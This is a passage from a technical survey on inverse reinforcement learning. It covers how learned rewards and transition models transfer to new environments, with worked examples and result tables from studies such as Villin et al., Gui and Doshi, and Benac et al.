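| State and action, with limited size | Two, with estimated policies | Loss limited by $\theta_2$ between the sources |

The guarantees in the last four rows all assume a soft-optimal expert with a known temperature, known source dynamics and an unchanged discount.

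The misleading forest rewards turned a difference of 0.01 into a large error only because they were enormous, so a learner that considers only rewards of moderate size can't make that mistake. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size and measure the distance between them relative to their scale, so in their framework even a small change in dynamics can cause a large error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards and measure the loss in absolute terms, so a small change can cause only a small loss.

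The two-expert results also assume that the reward doesn't depend on the next state. If it could, each expert would reveal only the average reward over each action's possible outcomes. On the satellite map that Herman and colleagues used, a move can have five outcomes, and two averages can't determine five rewards. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold for a restricted set of rewards.

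A learned reward that leaves out the next state can also fail to transfer. Suppose the expert earns 10 for reaching a goal beyond the forest, and a certain move reaches it with probability 0.3. Averaged over outcomes, the reward for that move is 3. In a target environment where the move succeeds with probability 0.8, it should be 8. A learner could recover the 3 exactly and still have the wrong reward for the target. The learner would do better to attach the reward to the goal cell.

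On their satellite maps, Herman and colleagues learned only two reward weights, one for the goal and one for brightness, so almost any shaping would produce a reward that no choice of weights could match. Using features also let the reward apply to the second map, which had different cells. A reward stored cell by cell would have had no values there. If brightness had been the wrong feature, however, the mistake would have carried over to the new map.

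Skalse and Abate prove that bad rewards can fit the demonstrations, but not that a given algorithm will choose one. They point out that a learner can do better if it favours the kind of reward that experts are likely to have, such as one that is zero almost everywhere. State-only rewards from a single source did transfer well in the mazes, where the task was to reach a goal.

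## Choosing source environments while the expert is available

Once the agent has moved to a new environment, the expert can no longer resolve what the source environments left ambiguous about the reward. But the learner can sometimes choose in advance where the expert will demonstrate. Villin and colleagues studied how to make this choice when demonstrations are hard to obtain and the environments must come from a fixed list.

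The learner is given a list of environments and the dynamics of each. In each of $n$ rounds, it picks one environment and receives $m$ trajectories from a soft-optimal expert with a known temperature. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner must find the weights $\theta$. The goal is low transfer regret in every environment on the list.

### How much an environment reveals

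An environment is informative if a small change in the reward would visibly change what the expert does there. For an environment with dynamics $P$, the learner measures this by the curvature of the optimal soft value $V^{\star}_P$:

$$I_P(\theta)=\nabla^2_\theta V^{\star}_P(\theta)$$

The number $v^\top I_P v$ is large if the expert would react strongly to a change of the weights in direction $v$, and zero if the expert would not react.

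At a temperature of 1, a single choice between two actions gives information $p(1-p)$ about the difference in their rewards, where $p$ is the probability that the expert takes the first action. If the soft values differ by 1, the information is about 0.20. If they differ by 5, it is only about 0.007. The expert then takes the better action 99.3% of the time, and would do almost the same if the difference were 4 or 6.

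Some changes have no effect however long the learner watches. In the earlier example with states X and Y, action 1 earns 1 and leads to X, while action 2 earns nothing and leads to Y. The expert's choices reveal only one number, the difference in value between the two actions:

$$R_1-R_2+0.9\,(R_X-R_Y)=1$$

The learner gets no information about any change to the four rewards that keeps this sum at 1.

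### Picking the next environment

The learner adds up the information from all rounds so far in a matrix $I_k$. It then looks for an environment that would tell it most about whatever it knows least. The *information gain* of an environment is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the new information to the information already collected:

$$g_k(P)=\max_v\frac{v^\top I_P\,v}{v^\top I_k\,v}$$

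Villin and colleagues prove that the regret in each listed environment is at most proportional to its information gain, provided the estimate is already fairly good. The environment with the largest gain is therefore also the one where the current reward might do worst. The full method has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, take the environments in turn ("round-robin") and watch the expert in each.
2. Fit the weights so that soft-optimal policies in these environments produce the same features as the expert, on average.
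3. In the active phase, compute every environment's information gain at the current weights and watch the expert where the gain is largest.
4. Fit the weights again, and repeat step 3 until the budget runs out.

Suppose that each demonstration gives one unit of information, but nine of ten environments are informative only about the penalty for forest, and the tenth only about the bonus for roads. After 100 rounds of round-robin, the learner has 90 units about forest and 10 about roads, so the largest gain is 1/10. With active selection, it would have about 50 units about each, and the largest gain would be 1/50. In general, the bound for round-robin grows with the number of environments, while the bound for active selection grows with the number of independent facts about the reward that the environments can reveal.

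The method starts with a warm-up because the information depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, and a poor early estimate could lead it to choose the wrong environments. The theory sets a very cautious threshold for ending the warm-up, which comes to more than ten million rounds with the experiments' settings (trajectories of 100 steps and a temperature of 1/20). The experiments ran for 100 rounds, and the two-phase method spent a third of those on the warm-up, so the guarantee does not cover these results.

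### What more demonstrations cannot fix

The target may not be on the list. For an arbitrary environment with dynamics $P$, the bound has two parts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

$$\text{Regret}(P)\;\lesssim\;\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{n\,m}+g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions in which the listed environments are informative, $d_\star$ is a similar number that also accounts for noise in the demonstrations, and $B_\theta$ limits the size of the weights. The first part shrinks in proportion to the number of trajectories. The second contains $g_\perp(P)$, the information that matters in the target but lies in directions that no listed environment covers. More demonstrations in the listed environments do not change $g_\perp(P)$, and the learner can reduce it only by adding a different environment to the list while the expert is still available.

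The example with X and Y illustrates this second part. In the target, both actions lead to X, so the expert's choice depends only on $R_1-R_2$, which is 1. Demonstrations in the source determine only the longer sum. The learner in these experiments starts from a reward of zero and changes it only in directions that the demonstrations give information about, so with unlimited data it would arrive at the smallest reward that fits. That reward sets $R_1-R_2$ to about 0.55 and attributes the rest of the expert's preference to X being better than Y. As a result, the agent takes action 1 in the target about 63 per cent of the time instead of 73 per cent. Adding one demonstration environment in which both actions lead to X would correct this, but adding more demonstrations in the original source would not.

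A mistaken assumption about the expert adds a third part that more data can't remove. If the learner misjudges how random the expert is, the bound on this part grows with the square of the mismatch.

### Results on random problems

Villin and colleagues tested the method mainly in the earlier experiment on small random problems, where a reward learned from one source did worse than a copied policy. They used 10 source dynamics, in which every action led to one fixed next state. The 1,000 unseen test dynamics were random, though most actions still led to only a few states. They ran the experiment 20 times.

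The comparison included an earlier selection method from *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022); GAIL, an adversarial method trained in one source; and RIME, the robust copying method from the earlier comparison. The table gives the worst regret over the unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Uniform sets | Irregular sets |
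|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the first round | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Policy copied from one source | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL from one fixed source | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | 26.62 | 96.06 |

On the uniform sets, using several sources reduced the loss far more than choosing among them did. Round-robin reduced the loss of single-source IRL by more than four fifths, and active choice improved on round-robin by only 9 per cent. The active rule visited the sources almost equally often. On the irregular sets, it concentrated on sources that resembled many others and on the most isolated one, and its loss was 36 per cent lower than round-robin's. However, the two kinds of set differed in more than evenness, since the second principal angle between sources averaged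 about 2 degrees in the uniform sets and 33 degrees in the irregular ones.

The warm-up was not worthwhile. On the irregular sets, the loss in the source environments rose steadily with the share of rounds spent on the warm-up, and round-robin throughout ended with about three times the loss of active choice throughout. Active choice had a smaller advantage on unseen dynamics, probably because its rule selects only for information that matters in the listed environments.

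If a laboratory has to book its environments before the expert arrives, it can use an offline version of the rule, which plans the whole sequence by computing the information at a reward of zero. With the best of three measures of gain, the offline version scored 12.64 on the irregular sets, almost the same as the online rule. But it did worse than round-robin in a separate test on mazes, so it is not a safe default.

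### Why copying beat a reward from one source

Villin and colleagues attribute the weak result of single-source IRL to the parts of the reward that one source does not reveal. But the copied policy also came from one source, so this doesn't explain why copying did better.

Copying turns out to be equivalent to planning with one particular reward. At a temperature of 1, set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it, $\hat R(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. A soft value of zero in every state then solves the planning equations, because

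$$V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)+0\big)=\log 1=0$$

An agent that plans with this reward behaves exactly as the expert did in the source environment, whatever the dynamics of its new environment. This holds only approximately when trajectories have a fixed length, as in the experiments. Copying the expert and single-source IRL therefore select different rewards from the same set, and the demonstrations give no reason to prefer either.

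The better choice depends on what the expert wants. In the example with X and Y, the expert wants to take action 1 for its own sake. Copying is then perfect in the target, while the smallest reward that fits gives a soft regret of about 0.02. If the expert had wanted to reach X instead, the two actions would be equally good in the target, and copying would give a soft regret of 0.11, compared with 0.04 for the smallest reward.

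The random problems had an independent random reward for each state-action pair, so much of the expert's preference was for the actions themselves, which probably favoured copying. Copying should do worse in tasks where the reward depends on reaching a place, such as the mazes where Fu and colleagues moved the wall.

### When an unsolvable maze is informative

In a second experiment, Villin and colleagues gave the learner 100 mazes, each on a grid of 49 cells. The expert earned a reward for waiting in any of three goal cells, each with a different random value. Roughly a third of the mazes had no path from the start to any goal. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 trajectories to reach the regret that round-robin reached with 100. The two-phase method caught up after about 60. They measured regret on these 100 mazes, not on new ones.

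The active rule often picked unsolvable mazes. In a solvable maze, the expert walks to a goal and stays there, which leaves the learner with little evidence about the rest of the map. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random through all the open cells, taking each of the five actions a fifth of the time. If waiting in one of those cells earned a reward of 0.1, the expert would wait there at least 65 per cent of the time at the temperature used in the experiment. Random wandering is therefore strong evidence that none of the reachable cells has a special reward.

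Kleine Buening and colleagues take the opposite view and warn that unsolvable environments "yield no information at all". They disagree partly because they want to find the cells that matter for performance. An unsolvable maze helps rule out rewards, but it can't reveal where a goal is. Its value also depends on the expert behaving as the model predicts when there is nothing to gain. A person in a maze with no exit might stop moving or follow the left wall, and a learner that assumed soft-optimal behaviour would infer rewards that don't exist.

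### Environment design

Kleine Buening and colleagues choose environments by possible loss instead of information. Their learner keeps a collection of candidate rewards, weighted by how well they explain the demonstrations so far. For each available environment, it finds the single policy that does best on average over the candidates, and it then picks the environment where even this compromise loses most:

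$$\max_{P}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{\star}_{P}(R)-V^{\pi}_{P}(R)\big]$$

If the result is zero, the same behavior is best under all the candidate rewards in any given available environment, and the average of those rewards is good enough for all the available environments. The rule ignores uncertainty that could never affect a decision. It has no guarantee on how many demonstrations the learner will need, and it takes many more planning runs to choose an environment than the information rule does, because the information rule reuses policies the learner has already computed.

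In a maze with three goals and patches of lava, the learner could move the walls. When the maze was fixed, the expert always went to the nearest goal and the learner never found the other two. Randomly placed walls did not reveal all three goals either. When the learner chose where to put the walls, it located all three after two trajectories in each of three mazes.

They also ran tests in four simulated control tasks. The learner could pick from 20 variants of each task and was tested on 10 others. Every method received 50 trajectories. The table shows the average return in the unseen variants, on a scale where 0 is a random policy's return and 100 is the expert's.

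| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, chosen sources | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| IRL, random sources | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| IRL, one source | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copied policy | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Choosing the sources helped in the maze and in Swimmer. In the other two tasks, random sources did slightly better, by less than the margin of error. On Swimmer, copying beat every learned reward and even the expert. The changes to gravity and body shape probably had little effect on the best way to swim, so a copied policy lost little performance, while the learned rewards introduced errors.

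### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

A learner with more control over the task can learn a reward very quickly. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let the learner add a bonus or penalty of its choice to each state, which the expert takes into account. They assume a perfectly optimal expert and a reward between −1 and 1 that depends only on the state.

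In every state, the expert can either stay for good or move to a reference state with a reward of zero. If the expert stays, the state's reward, plus any bonus or minus any penalty, must be at least zero. Suppose the true reward is 0.3. With no bonus or penalty, the expert stays, so the reward is not negative. With a penalty of 0.5, the expert leaves, so the reward is at most 0.5. With a penalty of 0.25, the expert stays, so the reward is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for all states at once, and seven are enough to determine every reward to within 0.01, however many states there are.

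This shows how much a designed task can reveal, but the conditions are demanding. Each demonstration has to show the expert's behaviour from every starting state, and the expert must value artificial bonuses exactly as much as real rewards. If the environment is fixed and only the bonuses can change, the result depends on how much the expert's actions affect what happens, and bonuses reveal nothing where actions have no effect.

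Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in an order the learner can't control. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the human demonstrates the right one whenever the loss exceeds $\varepsilon$. With $d$ unknown reward weights, their algorithm makes at most

$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

such mistakes, which is about 4,400 for $d=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. In the worst case, any algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The bound is of little use to an agent that has already left its expert, because it relies on a correction after every mistake.

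### Learning an abstract reward from several sources

The information rule works only when a computer can list all the states. For robots with many joints, researchers have tried to find a description of the state that has the same meaning in every source environment. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, give the example of a simulated ant. Disabling different legs changes how the legs move, but the torso moves in much the same way in any good run.

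TraIRL trains a neural network encoder to compress states from two or more source environments into one shared set of abstract variables. A separate decoder for each source reconstructs the original states, which keeps the encoder from discarding too much information. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's abstract states from the learner's, and the method adjusts a reward on the abstract states until the learner's resemble the expert's. In the target environment, the agent receives this reward but no demonstrations, and learns a policy by practising.

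Gui and Doshi used 50 trajectories from two source environments in each test. The table compares their method's return in the target environment with the returns of the best rival method and an expert trained on the true reward.

| Target | Best rival | TraIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, no disability | 4,513 | 5,835 | 6,420 |
| Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | 2,585 | 2,918 | 3,369 |
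| Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled | 2,618 | 3,157 | 3,591 |
| Robot arm scratching an itch | −10.1 | −3.8 | −1.2 |

One Half Cheetah source had a disabled front leg and the other a disabled rear leg, so the target was in one respect easier than either. The transfer in the last row is harder because both sources were feeding tasks. However, all methods in that row also received a bonus for reaching the true goal, so the learned reward did not have to provide it.

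For transfer, TraIRL requires the expert in each source and the best policy in the target to visit similar abstract states. No one can check this beforehand without knowing the target's best policy. Gui and Doshi checked it afterwards and found distances between source and target of 0.55 to 0.79 in the abstract variables, compared with 2.1 to 3.0 in the original ones. But a smaller distance doesn't by itself show that the abstraction is good, because an encoder that mapped every state to the same point would reduce the distance to zero.

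The sources and target in most of these tests shared a goal. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) covers targets that combine familiar dynamics with a familiar goal in a new pairing. For instance, the learner may have seen a robot with weak joints run slowly and a healthy one run fast, and now has to make the weak one run fast. The method trains one encoder for dynamics and another for goals. Each learns to give similar outputs for states that share its own factor and the same stage of the task, even if the other factor differs. For each encoder, the method measures how similar a state's output is to the expert's average output, and the reward is the sum of the two similarities.

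On new pairings of goal and dynamics in four simulated tasks, ConTraIRL achieved 93 to 97 per cent of the expert's return, while TraIRL achieved 50 to 57 per cent. When only the dynamics changed, both achieved 96 to 98 per cent. A version of ConTraIRL with a single encoder for both goal and dynamics achieved 27 per cent on the ant task, compared with 93 per cent for the original.

These results do not carry over to an agent without demonstrations in the target. ConTraIRL also received a fifth of the states from one expert trajectory in the target, which Gui and colleagues call anchors. On HalfCheetah, it scored 95 per cent of the expert's return with these anchors, 53 per cent with half as many, and 4 per cent with none. The other methods scored between 3 and 6 per cent without anchors. Gui and colleagues state that they did not aim for transfer without any target data. ConTraIRL also needs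 labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Even with well-chosen source environments, a set of rewards usually fits the demonstrations equally well, and the agent still has to decide how to act. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three ways of deciding.

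Suppose that two rewards, A and B, fit the demonstrations, and the target offers three routes.

| Route | Value under A | Value under B | Regret under A | Regret under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 20 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Swamp | 0 | 16 | 20 | 0 |
| Road | 13 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Many IRL methods use the first reward they find that fits the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli call these "best-case" methods, because they work well only if that reward happens to be the right one. Here the agent would choose the forest or the swamp and risk a regret of 12 or 20. Copying from a single source and learning the smallest reward that fits are both choices of this kind.

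A cautious agent would minimise its worst regret over the whole set and take the road. This rule needs a limit on the size of the rewards, because otherwise the worst regret is infinite for every policy. The usual limit, from −1 to 1 for each entry, is arbitrary and can influence the decision. The best policy under this rule is also hard to compute in general. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) develop the cautious approach further. They measure how much performance an application can lose because the data fit more than one reward, and then maximise performance under the worst reward that fits. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower task of comparing two given policies, with guarantees on how much data and computation it needs.

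The third rule minimises average regret. If A and B are equally likely, the forest has an average regret of 6, the road 7 and the swamp 10, so the agent takes the forest. This rule is easy to apply because value is linear in the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^{\star}(R)-V^{\pi}(R)\big]=\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^{\star}(R)\big]-V^{\pi}\big(\mathbb{E}_R[R]\big)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, so the agent only has to plan once, with the average reward. The result depends on the weights. If B is three times as likely as A, the swamp becomes the best choice.

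Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 favours some expert behaviour in advance. Suppose one action ends the task and another leads to a room with two further options before the task ends. If all four rewards are drawn at random from this range, with a discount of 0.9, the action that leads to the room is better about 62 per cent of the time, because the agent can pick the better of the two options there. They propose weights that do not favour any policy the expert might demonstrate, derive a formula for the resulting average reward, and estimate that average from recorded demonstrations alone.

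The average of these rewards is a reasonable choice when nothing else is known about the expert. If more is known, for example that people usually care about reaching places and not about individual moves, a weighted average that reflects this should do better. The rule also assumes that the learner knows how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward, and that the source and target have the same states and actions. The agent still needs the target's transition model to plan with the average reward.

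## How a transition model carries over

An agent that cannot sample the target environment must plan there using transition probabilities estimated from source data. This is possible only if the model describes something that both environments share.

### Places and features

The simplest transition model is a table with a row for each cell and action. On a map of 400 cells, with five actions and five possible outcomes, the table has 8,000 free numbers. None of them applies to a new map, because its cells are different. A model whose rows refer to terrain types applies wherever those types recur. The terrain model that Herman and colleagues moved to their second map had only 36 free numbers. Such a model also has to express outcomes as moves, such as "one cell north", because a label like "cell 213" doesn't mean the same thing on every map.

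Terrain cells that share a row also pool their data. If an agent moves north through forest from ten different cells, a transition table indexed by cell gets one observation in each of ten rows, while a table indexed by terrain gets all ten in a single row.

This approach also works outside simulated grids. *CORL* (2012) describes a robot that learned separate dynamics for carpet and rocks. For some actions, the learned movements varied more on rocks, and using several terrain types worked measurably better than treating all ground alike. *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026) applies the same idea to a neural network that predicts how an off-road vehicle's state changes. The wheels slip much more on soft soil than on rigid ground, so the same action in the same state has different results. The network therefore receives a two-number terrain code at every step, [1, 0] for rigid ground and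 [0, 1] for soil. A third surface, such as ice, would have no code, so the network would have to treat it as one of the other two.

### Three sources of error

Suppose half the source's forest is dense, where each move succeeds with probability 0.1, and half is thin, where each move succeeds with probability 0.5. The target has only thin forest, and rain has softened the ground there. The learner has a single category, "forest", for both kinds.

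| Quantity | Success probability |
|---|---|
| Learner's estimate from ten forest moves | 0.27 |
| True average over the source's forest | 0.30 |
| True value in the source's thin forest | 0.50 |
| True value in the target's thin forest, after rain | 0.40 |

The gap between 0.27 and 0.30 is estimation error, which shrinks as the learner collects more source data. The gap between 0.30 and 0.50 arises because the category "forest" leaves out density, and more data would only make the learner more confident in 0.30. The gap between 0.50 and 0.40 is a real change in the dynamics, which source data cannot reveal.

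The source data sometimes contain evidence of a missing feature. If success rates differ between forest cells by more than chance would explain, the forest category is too coarse. But an expert who can see the density will mostly walk through thin forest, so the data will include few moves through dense forest and the difference will be harder to detect. If nine of every ten forest moves are in thin forest, the average success rate in the data is 0.46 rather than 0.30.

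### Estimates from few observations

The smoothed counts introduced earlier include one imaginary observation for each of the five outcomes, so with no data they give every outcome a probability of 0.2. In forest, the true probability is 0.3 for success and 0.175 for each of the other four outcomes, so the absolute errors sum to $0.1+4\times0.025=0.2$, on a scale from 0 to 2. On open ground, the true probabilities are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the errors sum to $0.6+0.1+0.1+0.2+0.2=1.2$.

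The default guess is six times as wrong for open ground as for forest. This error does little harm when the expert avoids forest, because there is plenty of data on open ground, where the guess is worse. It would do much more harm if the expert rarely tried the reliable actions.

Three successes in ten forest moves give an estimate of $(3+1)/(10+5)\approx0.27$. This is close to the truth, but another ten moves could easily have included only two successes and given an estimate of 0.2. The difference matters on the map where the agent can take four moves through forest or fourteen around it. An agent that knows the open ground well chooses the forest when its estimate is above about 0.23. It correctly chooses the forest about 62 per cent of the time with ten recorded forest moves, and about 80 per cent with forty.

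### Constraints from the expert's choices

The expert's choices can supplement these counts. Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, assume that the learner knows the reward and that the expert takes only near-best actions, those whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Any plausible transition model then has to satisfy two constraints:

$$Q^{\star}(s,a)-Q^{\star}(s,a')\ge\varepsilon\quad\text{if the expert takes } a \text{ but never } a'$$

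$$|Q^{\star}(s,a)-Q^{\star}(s,b)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{if the expert takes both } a \text{ and } b$$

At the edge of the forest, the detour is again worth 5 and a forest move with success probability $p$ is worth $10p$. Let $\varepsilon$ be 1. If the expert never enters the forest, $10p$ can be at most 4, so $p\le0.4$. If the expert sometimes enters and sometimes goes around, $p$ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Unlike in the soft-optimal model, how often the expert takes each action does not matter.

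Their faster method, inverse transition learning (ITL), searches the transition models that meet the constraints for the one closest to the smoothed counts. This is difficult in one step because the action values depend on the whole model. ITL therefore holds part of the value calculation fixed at the latest estimate, solves the easier problem, recalculates the values and adds new constraints. It repeats these steps until the model satisfies all the constraints.

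The Bayesian version (BITL) draws many models that fit both the counts and the constraints. An earlier form, *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2023), gave the learner the expert's policy. For each action the expert avoided, it redrew the outcome probabilities until the action looked bad enough. The 2026 version has to infer from the data which actions the expert considers acceptable. It moves through the possible models step by step and bounces back whenever it reaches the edge of the permitted region. It discards 20 to 60 per cent of its draws, whereas drawing models and then checking them would discard nearly all.

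### Moving the wall

Benac and colleagues tested transfer on a grid of 25 cells, where the agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. A move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise ends in one of the cells next to the intended one. Each attempt to cross a "soft wall" incurs a penalty of 5. In the transfer task they moved this wall, kept the dynamics the same and gave every method the new reward, so a good plan needed actions that the expert had not shown. They also used random worlds of 15 states, where the states that had been best became the worst under the new reward.

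The table shows the share of states for which each method's plan gave a near-best action. The method in the last row uses a version of SERD's joint objective in which the reward is known.

| Method | Grid, original wall | Grid, moved wall | Random worlds, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed counts | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Smoothed counts with constraints (ITL) | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Sampled models | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
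| Sampled models with constraints (BITL) | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Soft-optimal expert (SERD-style) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The constraints improved both the single estimate and the sampled models in every column, though only slightly in the random worlds. Sampling many models helped on the grid but hurt in the random worlds, where BITL transferred worse than plain counts. BITL took about four hours per data set on the grid, while ITL took a third of a second.

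On the grid, BITL led to better actions than plain counts did, even though its transition probabilities were further from the truth, with a total error of 159 compared with 141. The comparison is uneven because individual sampled models scatter around their average. Models sampled without the constraints had an error of 160, so the constraints barely changed the error, although they greatly improved decisions.

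The experiment favoured the constraints in one respect. According to the paper's appendix, the data included every near-best action in each state they covered, so any action missing from those states was in fact bad. In a small real data set, an action may be missing by chance, and the method would wrongly treat it as bad.

The team also used records of 1,684 intensive-care admissions with low blood pressure, reduced to 36 patient states and four treatments. When the reward changed to ignore oxygen levels, ITL scored 0.97, the SERD-style method 0.68 and plain counts 0.58. Nobody knows the patients' true dynamics, so these scores cannot measure distance from the true optimum. For one state in which clinicians had never given intravenous fluid alone, plain counts treated all outcomes as equally likely. ITL's estimate was nearly uniform but favoured states with the same or better blood pressure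 and kidney function. The SERD-style method put all the probability on a single next state, which Benac and colleagues consider medically unrealistic.

An agent using BITL can also check, before it acts, whether its uncertainty about the transition model matters. For each pair of sampled models, it calculates how much value it would lose by following one model's best plan in the other. If the average loss is small, the remaining uncertainty hardly affects the decision. In the synthetic tests, a smaller average loss was associated with better performance. The check fails if all the sampled models share the same mistake, such as a missing feature.

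An extension that also learns the reward did almost as well as ITL in 20 grid data sets, including after the wall moved. But its starting guess for the reward already included the goal's location and its true value of 10.

### A robot that reuses its model

The wall experiment changes the task but not the place, so a table of cells can be reused. In *CAIMAN*, Yuan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with a simulated four-legged robot that pushes a box around a wall. Their model predicts the box's next position by adding a learned correction to a simple geometric rule. They trained it with one fixed destination, then reused the correction for randomly chosen destinations and kept updating it. The robot learned the new task considerably faster than one that started with an untrained correction.

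The robot used this model not for planning but to estimate how strongly its actions could affect the box, and it received a bonus for reaching positions where its influence was large. An inaccurate model would therefore slow learning down, whereas in a planner it could directly cause a wrong action. The model's inputs include the positions of the robot and the box but not the wall's, so whatever it learned about the wall would be wrong if the wall moved.

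### When the expert held false beliefs

Using a single transition model both to interpret the demonstrations and to plan can lead to a poor plan when the expert is mistaken about the world. Suppose the expert demonstrates on the map with a route of four forest moves and another of fourteen open ones. The expert thinks forest moves succeed with probability 0.1, so that the forest route would take 40 attempts on average, and therefore takes the open route, which averages 17.5. The real probability is 0.3, so the forest route would average 13.3. The target has routes of the same lengths.

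| Model used to interpret the expert | Model used to plan | Result in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | The agent infers a dislike of forest and goes around; regret 4.2 |
| Believed | Believed | The agent infers the right reward but expects 40 attempts and goes around; regret 4.2 |
| Believed | Real | The agent takes the forest route; regret 0 |

In the Lunar Lander study, Reddy and colleagues used both models to turn the player's action $a_h$ into the action $a$ that came closest to the result the player expected:

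$$a=\arg\min_{a'}D\big(P_{\text{believed}}(\cdot\mid s,a_h)\,\|\,P_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a')\big)$$

Players rated the statement "My intended actions were carried out" 5.25 out of 7 with this help and 2.75 without it. An agent that has only demonstrations would have to estimate the real dynamics from the recorded transitions, and an expert who wrongly fears the forest provides few useful transitions there.

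Inverse transition learning would misestimate the dynamics with such an expert, because it assumes that the expert's choices are nearly optimal under the real dynamics. The detour would force its estimate for the forest below about 0.23. Because its constraints are strict, even thousands of recorded forest moves could not raise the estimate to the true 0.3. With SERD's objective, however, enough recorded transitions can outweigh the evidence from the expert's choices.

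### Why planners exploit model errors

A planner compares many routes and picks the one that looks best. A route may look good because it is good or because the model overestimates it. The more routes the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that the model overestimates.

For example, suppose the agent knows a road that takes 8 attempts. It could also take any of ten unfamiliar routes, each of which actually takes 10. Its estimates for these are wrong by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 2. Each unfamiliar route has only a 16 per cent chance of looking better than the road, but the chance that at least one does is 82 per cent. On average, the best-looking unfamiliar route appears to take 6.9 attempts. The agent therefore usually leaves the road and has a regret of 2, even though its estimates are correct on average.

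The danger is greater in a target environment, where the planner may have to compare many routes that the data hardly cover.

One remedy is to penalise uncertainty, as Offline ML-IRL does. If the agent in the example adds one standard deviation to each unfamiliar route's estimate, its chance of leaving the road falls from 82 to 21 per cent. Adding two lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. But the penalty can also make the agent miss routes that really are better. If one of the unfamiliar routes really took 5 attempts, an agent that added two standard deviations would reject it 69 per cent of the time.

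### Planning for the worst model

Another remedy is to choose a set of plausible transition models and find the policy that does best under the worst of them. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) brought this idea into IRL in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. In their setting, the agent can plan in its own environment but doesn't know the dynamics of the different environment where the expert gave demonstrations. The agent looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did, which can fail badly when the dynamics differ.

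In their example, one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad state, with rewards of 1 and −1 respectively at every later step. In the expert's environment the good action fails 10 per cent of the time, so the expert ends up in the bad state that often. The good action never fails in the agent's environment, so to match how often the expert visits each state, the agent has to choose the bad action 10 per cent of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, this reduces the agent's expected return from 9 to 7.2.

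Viano and colleagues bound the loss from such a mismatch. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy the method would learn if the expert had demonstrated in the agent's own environment, and $\pi_2$ the policy it learns from the mismatched demonstrations. When both are evaluated in the agent's environment, with dynamics $P_T$,

$$\big|V^{\pi_1}-V^{\pi_2}\big|\le\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|P_T(s'\mid s,a)-P_S(s'\mid s,a)\big|$$

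Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The bound compares two learned policies. It does not bound transfer regret, because $\pi_1$ may itself fall short of the true optimum. The bound is also loose, although the paper calls it tight. For the example, it allows a loss of 18, ten times the actual loss of 1.8. At a discount of 0.99, changing one action's success probability from 0.30 to 0.31 is enough for the bound to allow a loss of 198 times $R_{\max}$, almost the largest possible difference between any two policies.

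Their robust method adds an imaginary opponent who takes control with probability $1-\alpha$ at each step and makes the worst available move. This is a tractable substitute for searching every model in the set. In the example, an opponent who intervenes 10 per cent of the time accounts for all the expert's visits to the bad state. The agent can then always choose the good action, and its loss disappears.

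In tests on grids, the ordinary method got worse as the expert's environment became noisier, while the robust method stayed close to the best possible performance. The robust method did slightly worse than the ordinary one in some cases with little noise. The main plots show results for the best of four settings of $\alpha$, but an agent without access to the true reward could not have known which setting was best. Viano and colleagues suggest setting $1-\alpha$ to half the estimated distance between the two transition models, which requires at least a rough model of the source environment.

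An agent that plans with a learned model can apply the same principle to uncertainty in that model. Suppose it considers any forest success probability between 0.2 and 0.4 plausible. On the map with four forest moves or fourteen open ones, it plans for the lowest of these, 0.2, so it expects the forest to take 20 attempts and goes around. Going around has a regret of 4.2 attempts if the true probability is 0.3, but takes 2.5 fewer attempts on average than the forest if it is 0.2.

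### Correcting the model in the target

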